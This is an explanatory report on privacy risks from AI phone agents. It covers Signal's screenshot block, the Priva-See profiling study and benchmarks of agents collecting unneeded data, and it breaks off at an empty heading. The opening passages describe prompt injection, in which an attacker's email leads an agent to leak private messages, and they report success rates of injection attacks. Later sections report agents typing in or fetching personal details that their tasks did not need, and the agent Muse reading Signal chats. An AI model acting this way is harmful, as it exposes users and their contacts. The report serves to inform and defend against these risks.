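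Prompt injection, which Google warns of in screen automation, may let an attacker obtain private messages without access to the phone or the account. It works because a language model receives both the user's request and a stranger's email as text and can mistake the email for the request. An agent can leak messages this way only if it reads the attacker's text, has access to the messages and can send data out. An assistant that only answers questions on the phone is therefore a much poorer target than one that manages a mailbox.

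The companies treat prompt injection as an unsolved problem. OpenAI, as quoted by Xcelcor, says its defences reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". Sheasha expects attacks on Muse through the data it reads, and describes a separate program called Sentinel that checks everything leaving the virtual computer and asks the user for permission where necessary. Meta takes the threat seriously enough to pay up to $130,000 for a successful attack that affects a single user, but the reward doesn't measure how often such attacks work.

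In August 2025, Anthropic published results from testing planted instructions against a version of its Claude model that operates a web browser. Across 123 test cases, the instructions worked 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% of the time with them. The defences halved the success rate, but about one attack in nine still worked, which is enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails at almost no cost. These were deliberate attacks on an early browser agent, so the figures are a poor guide to the chance that an ordinary email will compromise a phone agent in late 2026.

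Conventional security flaws are also a danger. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported a flaw that could have let a Muse user break out of the virtual computer meant to contain them and reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. Meta fixed it before launch. But Muse depends on keeping each user's agent inside its own virtual computer, and a flaw in that barrier could affect many people at once.

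### Exposure through other people's phones

Almost all the controls described so far belong to the person who uses the agent. Ben can shorten Google's retention period, opt out of training or delete his history. Ana can't do any of this for her messages in his account, and usually won't know they are there.

Google acknowledges that it processes personal data about other people when a user supplies it, for example by asking for a summary of an email from a named contact. For European users, it justifies this by its own and third parties' "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require the contact's consent. It also tells users to upload only content they have the rights and permissions to use. Taken literally, this would require Ben to ask Ana before letting Gemini read her message, which hardly anyone will do for a question about a café.

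The earlier one-in-ten example for group chats is one case of a general formula. Let *p* be the probability that any one other member has a phone that exposes the chat, and *n* the number of other members. Each of them keeps the chat private with probability 1 − *p*. If their phones are independent of one another, all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one exposure is:

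1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 0.2, a figure invented for illustration, the chance is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%, with five other members and about 89% with ten. Nobody has published a real value for *p*, which would vary with the country, the phones people own and how often they use an assistant.

Independence is also a generous assumption, because friends and relatives often buy the same kind of phone and copy one another's settings, so exposures cluster in some groups. In the extreme case where the members' phones either all expose the chat or all keep it private, the chance stays at 20% however large the group. Real groups presumably fall between this extreme and full independence.

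The result also depends on what counts as exposure. If it means that an agent reads the chat, *p* includes requests that never leave the phone. If it means that a company receives the chat and keeps it, *p* is lower. Suppose that only a quarter of the exposing phones send the chat to such a company, which is another invented figure. Then *p* falls to 0.05, and the chance of exposure in a group with ten other members falls from 89% to about 40%. Better safeguards at Apple, Google or Meta would lower it further, but to be sure, a member would have to ask all ten others which agents they use and how those agents are set up, and ask again after every update.

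## What a model can infer from a phone's contents

A company that receives part of a phone's contents can also guess things nobody wrote down, such as the owner's income or religion. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, by a Harvard-led team (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), provides the best evidence on how well this works. The team built a system named Priva-See, which 465 people in the United States ran on their own phones. The researchers modelled it on an advertiser's system, not an assistant like Siri AI, because they wanted to know what advertising companies could learn by giving phone data to language models.

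### How Priva-See works

Participants installed an app that asked for their photos, calendar, location and contacts, and on iPhones also their reminders. It uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location, and only ten photos. The app picked photos that were likely to be sensitive, favouring screenshots and photos in folders with words like "private" or "secret" in their names. It sharpened pictures of receipts and identity documents so a model could read them.

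On the server, one Llama model processed the text and another processed the photos. Meta had released both in 2024 for anyone to download. The researchers prompted them to guess at sensitive matters, including politics, relationships and medical diagnoses, and to explain each guess. A further step kept the five guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. All this took under three minutes on average. The researchers then showed participants the five guesses in the app and asked how accurate each one was and how comfortable they felt about it.

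One participant's calendar contained a note about taking Concerta and having side effects, and an event called "Happy 2 Months on Concerta". Concerta is a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The model concluded that the participant had a history of struggling with ADHD and was taking Concerta for it, and the participant rated this as accurate. Going by its explanation, the model used general knowledge to infer the condition from the drug's name.

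A person could easily have made the same guess, but hardly anyone would read thousands of a stranger's calendar entries to do so. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) argues that the cost of such searches has always protected ordinary people's privacy. The agents it tested answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost. These agents used only sources that anyone can query online, so keeping agents out of phones would not stop this kind of profiling.

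The table gives some of Priva-See's guesses that participants confirmed, with each category's share of all guesses. Location was the largest category, at 24.7%. A guess could fall into more than one category.

| Category | Share of guesses | A confirmed guess | What the model went by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial status | 17.4% | The user has applied for nutrition benefits | A calendar entry about applying |
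| Medical conditions | 8.5% | The user or someone close to them has a condition related to rheumatoid arthritis | "Rheumatoid Center" among the contacts |
| Religion | 4.5% | The user or someone close to them is involved with Unitarian Universalism | Several calendar events |
| Politics | 2.4% | The user is probably active in local Democratic politics | Contacts labelled as a precinct chair and a poll greeting group |
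| Sexual orientation | 1.4% | The user or someone close to them is LGBTQ+ | The dating app Grindr among the contacts |

### How often the guesses were right

Participants rated about two-thirds of the guesses at least somewhat accurate (48.8% accurate and 16.7% somewhat accurate). They rated nearly a third inaccurate (13.1% somewhat and 17.8% extremely) and were neutral on the remaining 3.6%.

Accuracy varied with the data the model mentioned in its explanation. It was highest for telephone area codes (62.3%), followed by calendar entries and reminders (59.3%), contacts (53.9%) and screenshots (52.9%). Area codes probably scored highest because they support only modest claims, such as where somebody has lived. The calendar result is more worrying, since people put medical appointments and court dates in their calendars. Priva-See would have read entries like Ben's, which contained the address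 of Ana's friend.

Radway and colleagues give no accuracy figures for individual traits, so it is unclear whether the models were better at religion, say, than at health. They compare their overall result with an earlier finding that large data brokers were right about people's age and gender only 24.4% of the time. That comparison is shaky because the brokers had to get a particular answer right, whereas Priva-See could choose what to guess about and discard its weaker guesses. In addition, 23.9% of its guesses were about "the user or someone close to them", which is much easier to get right than a claim about one person. The ratings also don't measure how much the models missed.

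The researchers consider their figures a lower bound, because an advertising company would have more data, better models and more computing time. They are probably right. Ten photos is a tiny part of most people's libraries, and models have improved a great deal since 2024.

### Wrong guesses and other people

Of the errors that participants explained, 33.3% concerned money. The model often inferred that someone was well off because they were in a well-off area. Another 18.7% concerned timing, such as treating a past involvement as current, and 11.9% attached a correct fact to the wrong person. For example, the model inferred that a user owned or rode a horse from photos of the user's daughter standing next to one.

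That mistake matters little to an advertiser, because the parent of a rider may well buy riding gear. Other buyers of personal data could do more harm with a wrong guess. Radway and colleagues note that some already use such data to decide who is eligible for public benefits, and a person wrongly judged wealthy by a model could lose money they need. One participant whose income the model had overestimated wrote "I am so broke" and did not want the tax authorities or a burglar to believe otherwise, but another was happy for people to think they were rich.

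In one explanation, the model used a neighbourhood's voting history and reputation for inclusivity as evidence that the user leaned Democratic and might be involved in the LGBTQ+ community. That guess could endanger the user in a place where officials or neighbours are hostile, even if it were false. The user couldn't correct it without knowing about it.

Many of the guesses concerned people who had never installed the app. Family members or relationships featured in 9.6% of the guesses and children in 2.2%. The system used a calendar event consisting of a name and the word "Ultrasound" to work out that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant. This supports Whittaker's complaint that one person's software exposes everyone they deal with, and the researchers, unlike Whittaker, have no messaging app to defend. Some participants saw the problem themselves. One, whose phone contained signs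 of a connection to addiction recovery, didn't want it to be obvious which of their acquaintances were in recovery.

Participants were comfortable with 66% of the guesses they rated accurate, but only 27% of those they rated extremely inaccurate. When an accurate guess made someone uncomfortable, it was usually because the subject was sensitive.

After the experiment, participants were less comfortable giving a social media app any of the four kinds of data, and the drop was largest for photos. In a final optional question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they would share more. Participants stated these intentions just after the researchers had shown them a privacy risk, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have exaggerated their concern.

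The change of heart suggests that many people hadn't realised what they were agreeing to. Wang and Feamster (2026) surveyed 240 Americans for *Beyond PII* and found that they did only slightly better than chance at anticipating what a model could infer from a piece of text. A permission request that only names the calendar is unlikely to help people much in anticipating those inferences.

### From advertisers to phone agents

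The participants differed from phone owners in general. Radway and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them $15 each. About half of the eligible people did not accept or consent, and those with the most to hide were presumably more likely to drop out. Those who stayed could limit what they shared to ten photos and thirty contacts. Both effects would make phones look less revealing than they are. The sample also had more low earners, with 28.7% of participants earning under $25,000 a year, against 8.2% of the US population by the paper's figures. Guessing income from a neighbourhood probably fails more often for them than for the general public.

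A bigger limitation for the November warning is that Priva-See did not directly collect messages or emails, which are two of the three kinds of data in Politico's report. Its data included messages only when a participant had taken a screenshot of them. The researchers also didn't observe Siri AI, Gemini or Muse building profiles of anyone. They told their models to look for sensitive traits, while an assistant asked to find a café's closing time has no such instruction. A company that kept the same data could run that analysis later, but whether it does depends on its policies.

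At least one commercial assistant, Dazzle, openly builds profiles from users' photos. It comes from a startup run by Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo. Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, галерея просто хранит фото?*, explains that Dazzle analyzes a user's photos and screenshots to infer their interests, habits, trips and close relationships, then recommends things like restaurants and holidays. Users can choose which photos it sees, and the company says it doesn't sell personal data or share it for targeted advertising. In one test, Dazzle recalled a trip from four years earlier but missed that the user's child could already roller-skate. It can also make what it has inferred available to other companies' agents, including Anthropic's Claude.

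*PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to phone agents, because it examines what a model could learn from the screenshots an agent takes as it works. The researchers invented 50 people and planted facts about them in screens from 16 Android apps. A typical task produced about 11 screenshots containing seven to ten personal facts. The researchers then asked five models to reconstruct the people's profiles. Because they had written the profiles, they could count both what the models missed and what the models got wrong.

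The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, got 71.2% of the profile details right, and the weakest got 41.2%. Unlike the Priva-See paper, *PriMobiBench* gives results by trait. GPT-5-mini was right 87% to 93% of the time about identifiers such as names and phone numbers. The strongest models scored 62% to 67% on social attributes, and most models scored below 50% on behaviour and preferences. For health, success rates ranged from 73% to 90% where the screen showed clear signs of a condition, and from 20% to 54% where it didn't.

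GPT-5-mini also did well on income, with a success rate above 80%, although income was the most common source of error in Priva-See. This is probably because Cen and colleagues had planted evidence of income, while on real phones the models often had little more than an address. Their percentages therefore show what a model can do with good clues, and real screens may contain fewer. When Cen and colleagues masked the sensitive parts of the screen that a task didn't require, profiling success fell by up to 58% and the agent's performance by only about 8%.

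### Agents that take more than they need

An agent can also collect or disclose personal data that its task doesn't require, without anyone trying to build a profile. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 300 tasks, such as ordering food or booking a doctor, in ten imitation Android apps. The apps recorded everything an agent typed, even in forms it never submitted. The researchers checked whether agents asked for data they didn't need, entered a phone number or email address again in a promotional box, or filled in optional personal details.

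Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, 82.8%, but it both finished the task and met the researchers' privacy threshold in only 47.2% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro, an older model from the family behind Google's assistant, completed 50.4% of tasks and did both in 22.0% of cases. The researchers admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and they ran the models in a test system rather than testing the assistants people have on their phones. All five models did worst at leaving optional fields blank. If a form has an optional box for a date of birth between two required ones, an agent that has the date tends to fill it in.

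Computer agents behave similarly when they fetch data. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 invented tasks that each required only limited data. In one, the agent needed two laboratory results and could request just those or the whole patient record, including the home address. The share of cases in which an agent took data it didn't need ranged from 6.8% for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models that completed more tasks generally took more unneeded data. Telling models to respect privacy helped, but more than half of the excess remained for every model tested. The researchers designed each case around a particular temptation, so the rates don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use.

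But more data doesn't necessarily make an agent more useful. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on the real Amazon and eBay websites in 1,080 runs, giving them background information that mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones, such as a divorce. The agents gave away irrelevant details about five times as often through what they clicked and browsed as through what they typed. Removing those details beforehand raised the agents' success rate by up to 17.9%.

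## How Signal's screenshot block works and where it stops

Signal's screenshot block is meant to keep AI agents from seeing chats, so that they can't take more information than they need. Signal first tried this on Windows, eighteen months before bringing it to phones.

### Microsoft Recall and the Windows block

Recall, which Microsoft announced in May 2024, takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and stores it in a searchable database on the computer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, points out that the database can retain disappearing messages. If Ben opens a disappearing message from Ana on a computer running Recall, Signal deletes it on time, but the database may keep its text. Whittaker and Tiwari called Recall a "centralized, high-value target" for attackers, since anyone who breaks into the database gets a record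 of what the computer's owner has looked at in many apps.

Microsoft quickly withdrew Recall after an outcry, then brought back a revised version about a year later. Signal thought the revised version still put its users' chats at risk. On 21 May 2025, Signal announced on its blog that its Windows 11 app would block screenshots by default (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*).

Signal's block uses digital rights management (DRM), which normally stops people from copying films. A Windows app can put a DRM flag on its window, and Windows then leaves that window blank in any screenshot. Microsoft promised in its documentation that flagged content would not appear in Recall "or any other screenshot application". Signal therefore had good reason to expect the method to work, but it couldn't block Recall without blocking its users' screenshots too. jlund complained that Microsoft had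 given developers nothing more precise, even though Recall already ignored browsers' private windows by default. Microsoft had evidently accepted that some windows should stay out of Recall's database, and it is hard to see why a private chat deserves less protection than private browsing.

Users can turn off the Windows block, which Signal calls Screen security, in the app's privacy settings, but must confirm a warning first. On its help page, Signal advises them to turn off Recall beforehand or add Signal to the apps Recall filters out.

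### Block Siri AI on the iPhone

Since November 2026, Signal has blocked screenshots by default on iPhones running iOS 27, through a setting named Block Siri AI in its privacy menu. The anoni.net community examined Signal's public source code for *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026). The setting appeared in the code on 2 November, more than two weeks before Whittaker announced it. Block Siri AI also covers the App Switcher, the view that shows a thumbnail of each open app. Signal already had an optional setting to hide its thumbnail there.

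The setting blocks more than its name suggests, because it also stops the user's own screenshots. Levytam (2026) reports in *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default to Keep Siri AI Out* that it blocks screen recordings as well, and that users can pause it for ten minutes. They can turn it off altogether in the privacy menu.

When Pogorelec took a screenshot inside Signal, it showed only the Signal logo on a white background. This confirms that the app blocks ordinary screenshots, but she doesn't report asking an assistant to read a chat. Her test is good evidence that the block works against Siri AI only if Siri captures the screen in much the same way as a person taking a screenshot. Signal's developers concluded that it does after months of investigation, and they had strong reason to get this right. A more direct test would be to ask Siri about an open Signal chat with the block on,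 then again with it off.

### Detection on Android

Signal's Android app already had an optional Screen security setting. Google's *Secure sensitive activities* describes a flag that developers can set on a window to block screenshots of it, and Signal's setting presumably uses this flag. Since November, the app has turned the setting on automatically when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Nobody can then take a screenshot in Signal on that phone until the user turns the setting off.

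Signal could have blocked screenshots on Android from the start, as it does on the iPhone. It decided against this because on many manufacturers' versions of Android, though not on Google's Pixel phones, it can't reliably tell when someone tries to take a screenshot after it has disabled them. The app couldn't explain why the screenshot had failed, and the user might conclude that the phone was broken. Signal therefore allows screenshots until an assistant appears.

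When the setting comes on, a prompt lets the user turn it back off. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* reports that the source code then keeps the prompt from appearing again for 90 days. That spares people who have already decided from repeated interruptions. But if the app also stops turning the setting on during that period, one hasty tap could leave every chat on the phone readable for 90 days.

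Signal's block is in place on the iPhone before anyone opens Siri, but on Android it turns on only when an assistant first tries to capture the screen, so the app has to react before the capture goes through. Whittaker writes that Signal prevents screenshots "when AI assistants attempt to capture screen data", which implies that it reacts in time. Users who don't want to depend on this can turn on screen security themselves in Signal's privacy menu, which blocks captures from the start.

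### The gap on the Mac

Signal doesn't block screenshots on macOS because it hasn't found a reliable way to do so. Apple lets Mac apps protect themselves only against continuous screen recording, but most agents take single screenshots. Signal's only recommendation for macOS 27 users is to add Signal to the Excluded Apps list in Siri settings.

This helps only with Apple's own software. The day before Signal's announcement, Google began rolling out a version of Gemini that can operate a Mac (Keverenge, 2026, *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning*). Apple's list controls what Siri, Search and suggestions can read, so there is no reason to expect it to restrict Gemini. If someone reads Signal on both an iPhone and a Mac, their messages may be well protected on the phone but visible to another company's agent on the Mac.

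### What the block misses

The block protects Signal's window, but messages can leave Signal in other ways. Whittaker admits that it doesn't stop an agent from retrieving content through the file system. It also can't cover notifications, which appear outside the app and which Gemini may be able to read. Users can hide the sender's name and message text from notifications, which works fairly well but makes notifications much less useful.

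Agents with accessibility permissions are harder to block because they don't need a screenshot. Whittaker asks for separate tools against such third-party agents, which suggests that Signal doesn't expect its own block to stop them. If she is right that many agents already use the permission, the November change protects people from Gemini and Siri AI but not from the agents they are most likely to have installed without much thought.

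On Android, Signal's automatic protection works only on versions where the app can detect the assistant, according to VPNLab.io's *Signal blocks Siri AI and Gemini from reading your chats*. Klosowski told readers that the block was on by default and that they needed only to update the app. That is right for iPhones running iOS 27 but too reassuring for Android, where the setting stays off if Signal doesn't detect the assistant. Users can solve the problem by turning the setting on manually, but mostly those who were already worried will do so.

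According to Signal's help page, Screen security prevents screenshots only on the user's own device. When Ana messages Ben, an assistant can still read her messages on his phone if he has turned the block off, or on his Mac, where Signal has no block.

The block would still have helped Ana in the earlier calendar example. With it on, the assistant should get no text from the screen, so Ben would have to type the address himself. The block probably helps most often in cases like this, because he is unlikely to override a warning for a calendar entry.

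### What users give up

People take screenshots of chats for good reasons. Someone who receives threats may need a copy for the police before the sender deletes them, and a traveller may want directions to read offline. On an iPhone, the ten-minute pause is a sensible compromise because the user doesn't have to remember to turn the protection back on. During those ten minutes, though, the app probably can't let the owner take screenshots while still blocking Siri, since it wouldn't need to block both if it could tell them apart. Signal also warns that disabling the block may expose contacts' messages as well as the user's own.

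Signal's screenshot block may interfere with tools that disabled people rely on. jlund acknowledged in 2025 that the Windows block could stop some screen readers and magnifiers from working correctly, and objected to making people sacrifice accessibility for Microsoft's AI ambitions. Yet Signal turned the block on by default for every Windows 11 user, and left those it affected to find the setting that turns it off. The phone version's effect on accessibility is less clear. A screen reader that reads text labels should still work, but a tool that captures the screen to enlarge or describe it might not. Android's flag can also keep a window off external displays that Android doesn't classify as secure, which could affect people who rely on a larger screen.

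Signal's screenshot block may affect some iPhone owners who don't need it. Signal describes the block as applying to iOS 27 and doesn't mention an exception for older iPhones or those in the European Union, which can't use Siri AI. If there is no exception, the block stops these owners from taking screenshots in Signal because of a feature their phones don't have. Those in the EU can turn the block off with little risk for now, as long as they turn it back on if Apple brings Siri AI to Europe.

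### Apple's and Google's own controls

Signal blocks everyone's screenshots because it has no way to block only an assistant. Apple can block its own assistant directly, and in October it gave iPhone users a way to exclude apps from Siri AI. Klosowski (2026) welcomed the change in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*. The EFF had asked for it in its Encrypt It Already campaign. Klosowski had found Siri AI's controls confusing at launch, when keeping it out of an app took several switches and the only simple alternative was to turn it off entirely.

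Since iOS 27.2, users have been able to choose apps that Siri AI may not read, under Excluded Apps in the Siri settings. Onscreen Awareness stops working in those apps too, so someone who has excluded Signal can't ask Siri about a chat on the screen. Siri also loses some useful abilities, such as reading out and replying to messages if the user excludes Apple's Messages app. According to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*, the EFF took such losses as a sign that the setting works. That evidence is reasonable but indirect, because a feature can stop responding while the system still collects the data behind it.

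Signal's block protects only Signal, while the iOS list of apps excluded from Siri works for any app, including those whose makers have never thought about AI agents. In *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri*, Evans (2026) recommends the list for sensitive work emails and plans for a surprise party.

For an iPhone owner who needs screenshots, Excluded Apps is a better remedy than Block Siri AI, because it stops Siri but still allows screenshots. Using both gives some protection if one fails. But Signal can't rely on Apple's list alone, because users have to add each app to it themselves. Most people never will, and their contacts would have no protection. Signal can turn on its own block for everyone who updates the app.

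Google gives users less choice because Gemini's screen context has no setting for individual apps. A user who wants to keep it out of Signal has to turn it off for all apps. Even then, the "Ask about…" button works, because the user presses it deliberately.

| Control | What it stops | Can users choose individual apps? | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Excluded Apps | Siri, Search and suggestions reading an app | Yes | Siri's help in that app |
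| Turning off Gemini's screen context | Gemini deciding for itself to read the screen | No | Automatic answers about the screen in all apps |
| Turning off Gemini's Device Assistance | Gemini reading notifications | No | Timers and other basic functions |
| Signal's screenshot block | Captures of Signal's window | It covers only Signal | Their own screenshots of Signal |

Google promised in *Android's Agentic Future* that users would be able to turn on Gemini's app automation for specific apps later in 2026, so it can't be withholding per-app control of screen reading because such controls are impossible on Android. Users will be able to let Gemini press buttons in a taxi app but not in a banking app, but they still won't be able to let it read the screen in one and not the other. It made sense to start with automation, since an agent that acts in an app can spend money or send a message,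 which is riskier than reading. In a messaging app, however, most of the danger comes from reading. The EFF wants Google to let users turn off both screen context and notification access for individual apps.

Apple's setting doesn't fully meet the EFF's demands either. The EFF says AI built into a device should never access encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in, but with Excluded Apps, an app is open to Siri AI until the user excludes it. Turning on Siri AI is weak evidence that someone wanted it to read their encrypted chats, though Apple could argue that it counts as opting in. The EFF would also like a setting that restricts Apple's AI features to the phone's own processor, similar to one Samsung has offered for Galaxy AI. With such a setting, Ben could keep some of the convenience without sending anything of Ana's to a server.

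### Missing documentation

On Windows, Signal could base its block on Microsoft's written promise about what Recall would leave out. For the phone assistants, Signal has had to rely on its own investigation, and Whittaker expects protecting users to become increasingly difficult without better documentation. An update from Apple or Google could change how an assistant works, and Signal might not find out until messages had already leaked. Signal therefore wants better technical specifications and a way for developers to opt their apps out.

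This makes the block partly a stopgap. Signal admits that the block is incomplete, and Whittaker says Signal is cautiously optimistic because companies including Apple and Google are discussing how their systems should treat privacy-sensitive apps. She hoped to have more to report soon but named no commitment from either company. Google and Microsoft declined The Record's request for comment on the November announcement, and Apple did not immediately respond.

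## How news reports framed Signal's move

Between 20 and 30 November 2026, news sites in several languages covered Signal's announcement. Many worked from the same blog post by Whittaker, but the sites framed the story quite differently. Some reported that an app had changed a setting, while others described a dispute between Signal and the makers of operating systems, or wrote about phones turning into surveillance tools.

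The Snowden comparison, part of the surveillance framing, came from Signal's Tiwari in an interview with Politico, according to TechSpot's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to keep AI agents from reading* (2026). The body of Whittaker's post doesn't mention Snowden, so reporters who relied on the post had no Snowden comparison to repeat.

### From a new setting to a surveillance story

In the first few days, most reports treated the block as a product change that users should know about. Keverenge's report appeared on Android Authority on the morning of the announcement. She explained what changes on each system, then asked readers to think about their banking, healthcare and workplace apps, which assistants might also read. At Help Net Security, Pogorelec explained the settings and tried the block herself. Shanklin (2026), in *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI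 agents*, also led with the new setting for Engadget, as did a Reuters report that Deccan Chronicle published in India as *Signal Restricts Screenshots To Block Gemini, Siri AI From Reading Messages* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots to stop AI agents reading chats*, relayed a report from the German news agency DPA on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, with directions to the right menu.

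SC Media's article for security professionals, *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026), linked the change to a wider trend of companies such as Amazon and Walmart putting up barriers against AI bots. The comparison is loose, because a retailer can turn away a bot that visits its website, whereas Signal is trying to keep out software that is part of the phone its app runs on.

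Smalley, writing for The Record, presented the story as a dispute. Her headline names Apple's and Google's operating systems as the source of the screenshots, and she writes that Whittaker "condemned" the companies for giving developers no good way to block agents. Rudra (2026) put Signal's demand for an opt-out directly under the headline *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri*. The word "radical" fits Whittaker's own statement that developers can't restrict agents without "drastic compromises" to how their apps work. Framing the story as a dispute is closest to Signal's own account, because Whittaker devotes a few sentences of her post to the new settings and far more to what Apple, Google and Microsoft should do.

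Reports about surveillance came slightly later, starting with Laranjeira's article in Executive Digest on 24 November. TechSpot's report the next day had a headline about screenshots but included Tiwari's Snowden remark by the third paragraph. The Ukrainian site InternetUA repeated the remark the same day, with Tiwari's first name misspelt. It took its text from another Ukrainian site, Speka, and credited Politico for the original reporting.

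Tiwari compared "the ability for billions of devices to permanently spy on their users" with the Snowden revelations. He was talking about an ability, but readers of an article about a block Signal has just introduced could easily think he meant that phones already spy on their users all day. TechSpot and InternetUA both included his further argument that governments could ask technology companies for the data agents collect. Without that argument, the comparison would make little sense, because Snowden exposed a government agency.

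These two reports also quote more people than the others. Besides Tiwari, they quote Gus Hosein, executive director of Privacy International, and Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the European digital rights group EDRi. Hosein and Domínguez de Olazábal share Signal's concern, so their quotes show that the worry extends beyond Signal, but not whether it is justified.

Reuter's article at netzpolitik.org fits none of these frames well. His example is a family chat that stops being private when "Uncle Dieter" has his AI assistant summarise it to save time. This is the best-supported version of the warning, because it requires only that assistants do what their makers advertise. The example also shows a weakness in Signal's response, since Dieter could still copy the messages and paste them into a chatbot.

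The table compares the reports on the points that matter most to a reader deciding what to do.

| Report | Threat named in the headline | People or groups cited | How it describes the block on Android | Limits it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keverenge | Gemini and Siri AI | Signal | Turns on when Signal detects an assistant | Files, Macs, some Android devices |
| Pogorelec | AI assistants | Whittaker | Turns on when Signal detects an assistant | Files, Macs |
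| Kitson | AI agents | Whittaker, EFF | On by default | None |
| SC Media | AI agents | Whittaker | Stops agents by default | Macs |
| Smalley | Apple's and Google's operating systems | Whittaker | On by default at first, then conditional on detection | Files, Macs |
| Reuter | AI assistants | Signal | Turns on when Signal detects an assistant, as on iPhones | Accessibility permissions, Macs |
| TechSpot | AI agents | Tiwari, Hosein, Domínguez de Olazábal, Meta | On by default | Calls the block temporary |

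Several reports quoted the phrase "existential threat", which Whittaker had used a year earlier. She uses it twice in the new post, first for the threat to Signal and later for the threat to "privacy at the application layer", which covers every independent app. Smalley and Kitson quote the first use, which makes her sound more concerned with her own organisation. Pogorelec quotes the second, which makes her sound more concerned with other developers.

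### Mistakes about the block

The most common mistake involves the phrase "by default", which appears in headlines by Shanklin and TechSpot and in a Deccan Chronicle photo caption about people's phones in general. The phrase is accurate for iPhones running iOS 27, but on Android only the detection runs by default, so many users can presumably still take screenshots as before. SC Media is more accurate than most because it says that the app stops *agents* from taking screenshots by default and doesn't say the same of users.

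Kitson tells users to check Signal's privacy menu after the next update and says a "new" item called Screen security will appear there on Android. The item isn't new, and Android users who check may well find it switched off. They could reasonably conclude that the update had failed.

Reuter makes the opposite mistake, writing that Signal restricts screenshots on both systems whenever it detects an assistant. On an iPhone, the block is already in place. He attributes this account to Signal's German press release, which he also cites for the claim that the protection is on by default. If he paraphrased the release accurately, Signal caused some of the confusion itself. Whittaker's English post distinguishes between the two systems.

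Smalley opens by saying Signal will stop screenshots for people using Google or Apple operating systems, which would include Macs, but she later explains that Macs are not covered. She also writes "Microsoft 11" for Windows 11, which is harmless. More seriously, she says Whittaker wants an easy way for *users* to opt out of data access, but Whittaker asks for a way for *developers* to opt their apps out. A user opt-out would have the same weakness as Apple's Excluded Apps, which most people will never set up.

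Smalley's account of third-party agents is also slightly inaccurate. She reports that Whittaker wants to stop them from accessing data without users' consent. But Whittaker is complaining about permissions that many users have already granted, so a rule that only required consent would change very little. Smalley also writes that agents pass data to "random" databases and servers, whereas Whittaker wrote of whatever database or server an agent is using at that moment. A company chose that destination, so it isn't random, even if a phone owner can't easily see where the data goes.

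The reports are more reliable about the block's limits than about how it works. Shanklin's summary calls the fix incomplete, and Deccan Chronicle uses the same word directly under its headline. Keverenge covers the gaps in detail in a two-minute article, so even a short report has room for them. Kitson mentions none of them. This is the most serious omission in the coverage, because his report is mainly practical advice and someone who follows it could think their chats are safe on a Mac.

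Many headlines warn readers about "your" chats without saying whose phones have the features. Kitson and Reuter wrote for Irish and German readers, whose iPhones can't run Siri AI, but neither mentions this. TechSpot notes that assistants have been slower to arrive in the European Union. The fullest treatment came on 30 November in *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*, which the anoni.net community also published in Chinese. It points out that neither Siri AI nor Gemini's automatic screen reading worked in Chinese yet, and warns that a contact's phone can expose a conversation, which was probably the more immediate risk for many of its Chinese readers.

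### What agents can do and what Muse did

Whittaker opens her post by saying that Signal is restricting agents from "potentially capturing" data, but a few paragraphs later she states as fact that the data "is captured". She doesn't describe a specific case in which Signal's developers saw Siri AI or Gemini take a chat and store it.

News reports varied in how clearly they explained when AI assistants read the screen. Pogorelec writes that assistants "can" read it and attributes the claim about capture to Signal. Keverenge adds that Gemini can analyse the screen when the user asks about something on it. Smalley writes that the agents "hoover up the data", and someone who read only her report could easily think the phone monitors the screen continuously.

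The stronger evidence that an agent had read Signal messages concerned Muse, which isn't built into the phone. On 20 November, the day of Signal's announcement, MovilZona's *La IA de Meta puede acceder a tus mensajes* (2026) described a Reuters investigation that found Muse had accessed private Signal messages on Android and on a Mac without breaking the encryption. So Signal is not alone in claiming that a popular agent can reach its users' chats. Whittaker's remark that agents like Muse exploit accessibility settings may refer to the same behaviour.

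The Spanish headline says that Meta's AI "can" access messages, purchases and bank details. This is broader than the finding but also weaker, because it omits that Muse had actually read Signal messages. Smalley overstates the finding when she mentions reports that Muse "broke into" Signal conversations, since the phrase suggests an attack on Signal's encryption, which Muse had left intact.

She mentions Muse only in her last sentence, and Keverenge, Kitson, Reuter and SC Media don't mention it at all. The headlines concentrated on Siri AI and Gemini, which Signal's block targets, although the best evidence of an agent reading Signal chats involved Muse, which the block may not stop. A reader who had installed Muse could update Signal, see the new setting and wrongly assume that it had solved the problem.

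### How the companies responded

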